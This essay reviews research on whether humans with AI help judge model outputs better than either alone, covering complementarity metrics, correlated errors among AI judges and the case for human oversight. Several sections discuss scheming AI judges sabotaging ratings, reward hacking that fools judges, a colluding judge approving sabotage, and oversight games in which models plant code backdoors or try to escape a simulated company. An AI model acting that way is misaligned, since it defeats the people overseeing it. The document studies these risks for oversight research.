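# Human-AI complementarity in oversight: can people with AI assistance judge model outputs better than either alone?

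## What complementarity means and how it is measured

Human-AI complementarity means that a combination of human and AI judgement is more accurate than the better of the two alone. The term comes from research on human-computer interaction, where a professional, such as a doctor, typically reads a prediction model's advice and then makes a decision. AI safety researchers apply the idea to judging whether the outputs of AI models are correct and safe. An output can be a chatbot's answer, a computer program, or the log of what an AI agent did during a task.

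Judging model outputs is part of oversight, which *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes as the monitoring, guidance and control of AI systems. During training, the model learns from these judgements, so a rater who approves a plausible falsehood helps train the model to produce more of them. Before release, developers use judgements to estimate how often the model fails. After release, a monitor reads the model's outputs or actions and flags the bad ones. The judge is the person or AI that does the rating at any of these stages.

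Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight more broadly, as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when they see a risk. They describe a person taking over when the system fails as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Detecting the system's errors is harder, and the hardest form is synergy, their term for complementarity, in which people and AI together outperform either alone. Oversight can be useful without achieving complementarity.

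AI can contribute to judging in two ways. With assistance, a human judge sees something an AI produced (search results, a critique, candidate answers, a verdict) before deciding. With hybridization, the human and the AI judge separately and a rule combines their judgements by pooling them or routing, which means deciding for each item whether the human's or the AI's answer counts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study. They also combine the two, since a router can pass an item to a human who then receives assistance with it. They place both under "amplified oversight", their name for methods that use AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. The more common name is "scalable oversight", which they avoid because it can also mean overseeing a very large number of outputs.

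### Two baselines

A human-AI team shows complementarity when it judges more accurately than either the human alone or the AI alone. Discussions of such teams often confuse this with the weaker claim that people judge better with AI help than without it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity in terms of loss, a measure of error on a set of items. The team's loss must be lower than the minimum of the human's loss and the AI's loss. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write it as a pair of inequalities, which require the final decision to be more accurate than the human's and more accurate than the AI's.

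When the AI is more accurate than the person, the first inequality is easy to satisfy. If a person who is right on half the items copies an AI that is right on 87% of them, their accuracy rises by 37 points even though they contribute nothing. Experiments show a milder version of this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal and colleagues list eight such studies, all reporting that AI explanations improved people's decisions, and conclude that in every one the AI would have done better by itself.

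The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations. Human-AI combinations performed better than humans alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

Comparing the assisted human with the unaided human is still useful. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case a better-informed human is worth having even if the AI alone would score higher. Oversight is often such a case, since a human may be involved because nobody wants to trust one AI's verdict on another. But an improvement over the unaided human doesn't show that the human catches anything the AI misses. For that purpose, it is more informative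 to compare the assisted human with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone.

Complementarity also has limits as a measure, and Ferrario and colleagues list several. It is relative, so a team that is right 55% of the time qualifies if its members are right 50% and 52% of the time alone. It ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort required to achieve it. It also depends on knowing the right answers, so researchers can use it to evaluate a method afterwards, but a judge can't use it to decide whom to believe about the current item.

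### The four-cell table

To see where a gain could come from, researchers can collect one human answer and one AI answer to each item in a set with known correct answers. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether only the human, only the AI, both or neither answered correctly.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | both right | only the human right (opportunity) |
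| **Human wrong** | only the AI right (risk) | both wrong |

The names opportunity and risk come from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who tested people and models on safety judgements. They make most sense from the position of someone who holds the AI's answers and is thinking of replacing some of them with human ones. In the opportunity cell the replacement corrects an error, and in the risk cell it creates one. Writing H = 1 when the human is right and A = 1 when the AI is right, with 0 for wrong:

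opportunity = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)

risk = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

The oracle ceiling is the accuracy of a router that picks a correct answer whenever either the human or the AI has one. It equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or equivalently the human's accuracy plus the risk. A real router cannot be relied on to reach this ceiling, since that would require always identifying the right answer, and no router can exceed it, because routing only chooses between two existing answers. Assistance could exceed it, because a person who reads the AI's evidence may arrive at an answer that neither had given before.

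How much could the oracle gain over the better single source? Human accuracy is "both right" plus the opportunity, and AI accuracy is "both right" plus the risk, so the AI is the better source exactly when the risk is larger than the opportunity. In that case the oracle's gain is the ceiling minus the AI's accuracy, which leaves the opportunity, the smaller of the two. If the human is the better source, the gain is the ceiling minus the human's accuracy, which leaves the risk, and now that is the smaller one. Hence:

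oracle gain = min(opportunity, risk)

If the AI is right on every item the human gets right, there are no opportunity items, and sending items to the human gains nothing, however many other errors the AI makes. A real router gets only part of the oracle gain. Compared with using the AI's answer on every item, it gets one more item right for each opportunity item it sends to the human and one fewer for each risk item. Sending items from the other two cells makes no difference.

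The accuracies of the two sources do not settle how large the cells are. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 items and the human on 70, the human's correct answers may all lie within the AI's, which puts the ceiling at 80, or the two may never be wrong together, which puts it at 100. What decides the matter is how far their errors coincide. Shi and colleagues measure this by the excess joint error:

excess joint error = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(human wrong) × Pr(AI wrong)

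The product on the right is the share of items on which both would fail if their errors were unrelated. A positive result means that the two fail together more often than that. With the accuracies held fixed, each additional point of excess joint error lowers both the opportunity and the risk by one point. Theoretical work reaches the same conclusion. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity is possible only while the AI is strong enough to help but too weak to replace the human, and this range narrows as the overlap between the human and the AI grows. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on error correlation and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.

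When studying assistance, it is also useful to measure human accuracy separately on the items the AI gets wrong and the items it gets right. An overseer can correct the AI only on the first group. Accuracy on the second group shows how often the human is right when copying the AI would have been enough.

### An example with 100 items

Suppose an AI judges 80 of 100 items correctly, and an unaided human judges 70 correctly. The human then sees the AI's verdicts and starts to follow them.

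| | Human unaided | Human assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 76 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 20 | 4 |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 18 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Human accuracy | 70% | 78% |
| Oracle ceiling | 90% | 82% |
| Oracle gain over the better single source | 10 points | 2 points |
| Human accuracy where the AI is right | 75% | 95% |
| Human accuracy where the AI is wrong | 50% | 10% |
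| Excess joint error | 4 points | 13.6 points |

The assistance worked by the weaker baseline, since the human's accuracy rose from 70% to 78%. All of that improvement came from items the AI already had right. On the AI's 20 errors, the human gave the correct answer ten times without assistance but only twice with it. The assisted human is still less accurate than the AI alone, and a router choosing between the AI's answers and the assisted human's can reach 82% at best, compared with 90% using the unassisted human's answers. If the experimenters recorded the human's first answers before showing the AI's, the router can still use them, which is a good practical reason for collecting them.

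Recording people's first answers also shows in more detail how they used the AI's advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. If people never change a first answer that matches the AI's, then with assistance they outperform the AI alone exactly when their correct overrides of it outnumber their mistaken ones.

Campagner and colleagues counted such patterns in seven clinical studies. In one, twelve radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their first answer, they were right 202 times and the AI was right 238 times. In another dozen cases, they changed an answer that they and the AI had both given, or reached a correct answer where both had been wrong. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone, so this team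 too beat the human baseline but not the AI baseline.

That failure happened in the opposite way from the one in the invented example. The radiologists gave up a correct first answer for a wrong AI verdict only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues group this study with others as examples of a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but these counts suggest instead that the radiologists trusted themselves too much. Readers could not distinguish between these two problems from team accuracy alone.

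### One rater or several

"The human alone" can mean an individual or a panel. Many studies collect several ratings of each item and take the most common answer, because voting cancels out some individual errors. If three raters choose between two possible answers and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, voting raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%.

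Voting can help even when most individuals are wrong, if there are many possible answers and the wrong votes are spread among them. Across the eight datasets on which Xu and colleagues compared people with a model, individuals averaged 43.5% and the vote 49.9%. Voting does not correct errors that people share. On SHADE-Arena, the only one of the eight where people judge whether an AI agent has been secretly sabotaging its task, the vote was slightly worse than individuals, at 42.2% against 43.8%.

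Choosing between an individual reviewer and a panel changes the size of every cell in the table. A panel usually offers more opportunity for complementarity but costs several times as much, and results from panels are weak evidence of how a single reviewer would perform. An AI judge's ratings can also be combined by vote. Jain and colleagues sampled their model 50 times for each item and took the most common rating.

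### Calibration and discrimination

A router needs a signal of which source is more likely to be right, and confidence is the obvious one. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Separately, it discriminates if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which specific answers are wrong.

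Suppose the AI from the example, which is right on 80 of 100 items, states 80% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't guide routing because no threshold separates the 20 errors from the rest. Sending 20 random items to the unaided human would give an average score of 78%, less than the AI alone. Now suppose the AI states 99% confidence on each right answer and 95% on each wrong one. Its average confidence is about 98%, which is 18 points too high. But a rule that sends every item below 97% to the human would send exactly the 20 errors. The human gets ten of them right, so the combination reaches the 90% ceiling.

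Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An error of zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets one would win by drawing one right and one wrong answer at random and betting that the right one has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

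AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that raises all of them by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Researchers can fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidences, but a rescaling that preserves their order doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling still helps when the router compares the human's confidence with the AI's and takes the higher, because the two must be on the same scale.

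A model that distinguishes imperfectly between its correct and incorrect answers has to withhold some correct ones to reduce its error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a model that errs on 25% of its answers and has an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper gives as typical of the literature. To bring the error rate among the remaining answers down to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. In routing, a human would handle those cases instead and might get them wrong.

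When a person judges with AI assistance, no separate router chooses between their answer and the AI's, so the person has to choose. Campagner and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both accuracy and how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. They add that knowing when they are right does not by itself guarantee that people will override the AI well, since they also have to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong.

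### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is that the human and the AI answer the same items, since the four-cell table can't be filled in otherwise. The conditions must also match in less obvious ways. One of two mistakes Shi and colleagues found in their own data was that, on one dataset, older ratings were accidentally included in the unassisted condition, which then had 7.26 answers per question against about 3.15 in the assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, and the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance. If independent raters are each right 70% of the time on two-way questions, going from three votes to seven raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to 87.4%.

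The other mistake was in the program that read the raters' replies. It accepted only one way of typing a list of true-or-false answers, so it dropped 25.8% of the unassisted ratings on one dataset but only 0.08% of those in an assisted condition whose interface constrained the input. This difference accounted for most of the assisted raters' apparent advantage on that dataset.

Researchers testing a router also have to choose its threshold on one part of the data and score it on another, because a threshold looks better than it is on the items used to pick it. Xu and colleagues used 40% of their items to choose the threshold and 60% to score it.

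Reliable reference answers matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy test, because errors in them can make opportunity appear where there is none. If an AI is right on all 100 two-way questions and a human is wrong on 30, the true opportunity is zero. But if a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, spread evenly, the human's mistakes will match the faulty answers on about three of those 30 items and be counted as corrections of the AI. Shi and colleagues required labels that were at least 90% accurate, which is sensible but still allows an effect of that size. A small opportunity measured against a strong model is therefore suspect until someone has checked the items by hand.

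Finally, measuring complementarity requires tasks on which both the human and the AI make some mistakes. Xu and colleagues left a set of short factual questions out of their routing experiments because the AI already answered 98.3% of the test items correctly, so even a perfect router could have added at most 1.7 percentage points. When Shi and colleagues screened more than forty candidate datasets, the most common reason for rejecting one was that a model was already close to perfect on it. They kept only tasks on which their screening model scored below 70%. Bansal and colleagues had gone further and picked items so that the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, reasoning that complementarity is easiest to observe when the two are similarly accurate.

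Choosing items because models find them hard is legitimate in a study of whether a method can work at all. But a ten-point opportunity on these items does not estimate how much a human reviewer would add to the same model's everyday output, where most answers may be right.

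## The argument that oversight needs humans and AI together

Researchers look for complementarity in oversight because they doubt that either people or AI models can judge model outputs well enough alone. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training and monitoring depend on accurate judgements of a model's outputs.
2. Unaided people make more mistakes as outputs grow longer, harder and more numerous.
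3. AI judges alone do not suffice.
4. Humans and AI make different mistakes.
5. Developers can exploit that difference in practice.

Premises 1 to 3 establish a need, and premises 4 and 5 are claims that combining human and AI judgement would meet it. Someone could accept the need but doubt that the combination would meet it.

### Premise 1: oversight depends on accurate judgements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a position paper on this dependence, *AI alignment is a human problem*. In it, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of training and use. People select the data, compare the model's answers, audit the finished system and monitor it in use. When an AI does the rating instead, people still supply the examples it learns from or write the rules it applies.

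Programs can check formal mathematical proofs, and automated tests can catch many faults in code, without anyone judging the output. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues focus on tasks that lack clear criteria for success, which they call "fuzzy". In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, it could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, and a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

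Training can tolerate more random error in judgements than systematic error. If raters compare pairs of answers and pick the worse one at random 20% of the time, the model still learns over thousands of comparisons to give the better kind of answer, because that kind wins 80% of the time. But if raters prefer whichever answer sounds more certain, extra ratings only teach the model to sound certain. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda is about systematic errors like this, which it traces to causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

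### Premise 2: unaided people fall behind

Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision. Two match this premise directly: people have limited attention, so they can review only so many items, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. The others are biased judgement, disagreement about values, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, gives examples of the biases. An irrelevant third option can change which of two answers people prefer, and people often stop searching once they find something acceptable.

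Delegation could make this worse. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the ability to notice what a contract leaves out, a skill learned by drafting. This is plausible, but the article offers the case as an illustration, without data. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, who did the checking themselves, became more accurate with practice.

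One objection is that checking is often easier than producing. A reviewer can confirm that a quotation appears in a source without being able to write the article. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that commercial pressure will push developers to work out how to evaluate AI-produced science in general, and that the solutions should also work for much of alignment research. The paper excludes from this claim work that resembles philosophy or long-range forecasting, where evaluation is harder and people's record is poor.

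Human reviewers also can't read every output when a model produces very many. A careful reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs sampled from a million can estimate a 1% failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. That is precise enough for many release decisions, but it doesn't stop a harmful action among the 999,000 outputs nobody read. The premise that humans need AI help is therefore stronger for monitoring than for measuring average quality.

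### Premise 3: blind spots shared by AI judges

AI judges are often more accurate than the people they would replace, so premise 3 can't rest on average accuracy. But an AI judge may overlook the same errors that the judged model makes, which is one reason to doubt it. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* compares this with science, where different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relied on one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose that source of correction.

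Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They developed a similarity measure, CAPA, with this form:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies but unrelated errors. Two models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When the models give plain answers to two-option questions, the numerator is twice the excess joint error defined earlier. CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it can use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option.

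Nine AI judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

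Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even across developers. They acknowledge that their data come from multiple-choice questions and show only a correlation.

The natural objection is that developers could obtain diversity by using several AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried this with nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To express how much independent information a panel of k judges provides, Kohli used the average correlation r between their errors:

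effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent judges, the majority vote was right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

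Newer and stronger AI judges had more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test of AI judges. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

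Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, accurate judges would all appear to fail on those items, and their errors would show a correlation above 0.4 even if their real errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise in a panel of ten weaker judges, consisting of five openly available models with two prompts each. Flipping up to 10% of the reference answers barely changed the correlation. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad labels affect their correlation much less than that of judges with an 8% error rate.

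These studies are evidence against treating a panel of leading models as a set of independent reviewers, but they do not establish that only humans can provide independent review. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, pairs of one leading and one weaker model had an error correlation of just 0.07. Kohli's data can't settle whether people would do better, because the reference answer to each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a large enough human panel would be right by construction.

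### Premise 3: sabotage by an AI judge

An AI judge could also give wrong ratings on purpose. Jain and colleagues warn that models may learn to scheme (pursue their own goals while appearing to cooperate) and could then sabotage the rating process. People can sabotage ratings too, but institutions have long experience deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this possibility. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, described two possible worlds in a 2025 talk summarised in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*: one where alignment is a security problem with the model as the adversary, and one where it is a search for training conditions that lead to good behaviour. He said we don't know which world we are in. Deliberate sabotage matters mainly in the adversarial world, while shared blind spots can cause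 failures in either.

Even if sabotage is a real risk, the overseer need not be human. Developers could use a weaker AI that they have more reason to trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how well that would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. Each model received an Elo rating, the kind chess players have, for each role. If the Guard is rated G and the Houdini H:

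probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points lower has a chance of about 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a player's rating in a game from its general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between chatbots. In their model, the game rating stays flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line above it, and levels off once the player has mastered the game. Whether oversight gets easier or harder as models improve depends on which role benefits more from extra ability. In Debate, extra ability helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more, because more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to detect.

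| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is correct | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

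The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates already allow for nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

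Engels and colleagues used simplified games, told the Houdinis to be deceptive, and tested no human overseers, so their percentages don't predict how well people would do. The relationship they modelled is still a reason to worry about human oversight, because developers can replace a weak AI overseer with a stronger one, but an unaided person's ability stays roughly the same as models improve. AI assistance might narrow the gap if the assistant itself can be trusted.

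### Premise 3: reward hacking against one kind of judge

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Training is good at finding such flaws because the model produces many outputs and learns to repeat whatever gets a high rating. Jain and colleagues suggest that a human-AI team could be harder to exploit, since a trick that works on one kind of judge may fail on the other.

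But if developers train a model on the team's ratings, training will favour outputs that fool the team. The protection that the second judge adds then depends on how developers combine the two judgements. Suppose 5% of bad outputs fool the AI and 20% fool the human. If both must approve every output and their errors are unrelated, 1% of bad outputs get through, at least until training starts to favour them.

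Routing offers less protection because only one judge's answer counts for each output. If the router accepts the AI judge's verdict whenever that judge is confident, the model being trained can learn to produce errors that the AI judge confidently approves, and no human will see them. The most accurate way to combine judgements on a fixed set of outputs may therefore be a poor choice for training. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set, so they did not test the claim about reward hacking.

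### Premise 3: people as the authority on what people value

Questions about values differ from questions of fact. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. They expect values to keep changing and doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

However, a single rating is a poor guide to what someone values. Raters may be hurried or inconsistent, and the wording of a question can change their answers. An AI that has learned from many people might be better than a rater's quick answer at predicting what the rater would endorse after careful thought. If the standard is careful deliberation by a committee, a good enough AI might predict the committee's decision too, so the committee wouldn't need to meet.

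The reply is that asking people is the only way to find out whether the prediction is correct, and that developers would have to ask again as values change. I find this convincing, but it supports a smaller role for people than rating every output. They could deliberate on a sample of cases, and developers would use their judgments to test the AI's predictions.

This also makes complementarity an awkward measure for questions of value. If a person's considered verdict defines the right answer, that person scores 100%, so no combination with AI can do better. Researchers can still measure whether quick human ratings and AI predictions together come closer to the considered verdict than either alone.

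### Premise 4: humans and AI make different mistakes

People and language models learn in very different ways, so they probably don't fail on exactly the same items. Their errors may still overlap, because models learn from text that people wrote and ratings that people gave. Training on ratings discourages the errors raters notice and leaves the ones they approve, which could make the remaining errors especially hard for people to see. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. Differences between human and model errors found with one generation of models may therefore shrink in the next.

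The direct evidence comes from comparing people and models on the same items. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, human accuracy fell less than the AI's on items where the AI was unsure. Shi and colleagues measured how much people and models overlap on safety judgements.

Goel and colleagues offer indirect evidence that different mistakes are useful. They studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and ends up outperforming it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two had been less similar at the start. On average, training raised the larger model's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%. The smaller model is sometimes treated as a stand-in for a human supervisor, but here it had already trained on the task and was initially more accurate than the larger model,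 so the result provides little evidence about a supervisor who knows less than the model.

### Premise 5: the difference can be exploited

A human who is far less accurate than the AI may add mostly noise, even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of two-way questions and the human on 60%. When they disagree, the AI is still right 93% of the time, so it is best to ignore the human on every item. The human's answer becomes useful only with a further signal of where the AI is weak. If the AI is right on just 55% of the items where it reports low confidence, and the human is still right on 60% of those, sending those items to the human improves accuracy.

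Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added five weaker AI judges to six leading ones. On RewardBench, the effective number of judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%, a difference of ten pairs out of 300. The weaker judges were 26 points less accurate than those three models on RewardBench but only about 6 points less accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that independence helps most when the additional judge is not much less accurate than the others.

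Human-AI combinations have succeeded in some experiments. For example, Jain and colleagues' routing method beat both humans alone and AI alone at fact-checking. But Vaccaro and colleagues' review found that, on average, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone.

Developers also need reliable reference answers to find out where people outperform the AI. Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect as models approach or exceed the abilities of the experts who would provide them. AI judges can't remove this need. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Premise 5 is therefore easier to establish on tasks where experts can still settle the answer than on the tasks that motivated the argument.

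### Three reasons to keep a human

The premises mix three reasons for human involvement: accuracy, independence and legitimacy. Each needs different evidence, and only the accuracy reason depends on complementarity as researchers measure it.

Accuracy is a reason to include humans in oversight only if they improve the final judgements. Testing this requires comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two is more accurate alone, on items like those the overseers will actually face.

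A human who judges independently can protect against an AI judge that may be untrustworthy, but average accuracy can conceal this benefit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs contain sabotage, the other 990 are harmless, and a colluding AI judge approves them all, which makes its verdicts 99% accurate. A human with a veto catches five of the ten but also rejects 99 harmless outputs, which lowers accuracy to 89.6%. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed attack would each do. To test for independence, researchers need to plant sabotage and see what people catch, including when their information comes through the suspect AI.

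Legitimacy concerns who is entitled to decide and who answers for the decision. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance, including whom a system is aligned for and what trade-offs that involves. Making an AI more accurate does not settle these questions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) describes human involvement as a safeguard for fundamental rights when automated systems make decisions about people, but warns that adding a human does not guarantee that protection. Assessing legitimacy requires evidence about whether institutions give overseers the information, time and authority to change a decision, and whether anyone can hold those overseers to account. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that academic and policy writers often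 confuse oversight with control, which makes it harder to design or evaluate systems meant to remain under human supervision.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind give versions of all three reasons. They expect people to retain some complementary abilities, they don't think developers should fully trust AI raters that might scheme, and they want people to confirm that AI systems follow human values. They also claim that effective human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires complementarity, and that without it there would be little rationale for keeping humans in most decisions. That goes further than their reasons support, because a human who guards against sabotage or takes responsibility for a decision can be worth keeping even if the AI alone would score higher.

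Voudouris and colleagues at AISI see the central task as amplifying human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work and exceed unaided human expertise. They want cognitive and social scientists to study the judgements themselves, which they think have received strikingly little study. This programme could succeed by making human judgements reliable enough to train AI on, even if the human-AI team doesn't outscore an AI judge.

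Others are more optimistic that existing methods will be enough or that AI can do most of the work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher interviewed for Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, left his AI safety job because he thinks current alignment strategies will be enough. But his view is about alignment in general and doesn't imply that AI judges can do without people. *Can we safely automate alignment research* comes closer to a case for AI-led oversight. It predicts that evaluation methods will improve enough for AI to take over much of the empirical research, but that prediction excludes scheming, which is the main reason for wanting an independent human judge.

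## What earlier research on human-AI decisions found

Most of the evidence on whether people and AI decide better together than alone comes from experiments outside AI safety, in which people diagnose a disease, spot fake reviews or classify images with a model's advice.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

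On average, human-AI combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. This loss is small, and it stays between 0.19 and 0.28 when any single effect size, experiment or paper is left out. The result depends heavily on whether the human or the AI is better alone and on the type of task. In decision tasks, people choose from fixed options, while in creation tasks they produce open-ended content such as a text or an image.

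| Experiments | Combination compared with the better single source (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. If human and AI errors were unrelated, picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have beaten the better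 of the two by about 15 points on the reviews and 14 on the birds. The room for improvement would then have been similar, and the results would have differed because of how well people chose between their own answers and the AI's.

Part of the pattern may simply reflect that humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who ignores the AI scores the same as they would alone, which counts as no change if the person is more accurate than the AI and as a loss if the AI is more accurate. Ignoring the AI can therefore explain some of the losses but not the gains, which require people to accept the AI's advice more readily when it is right.

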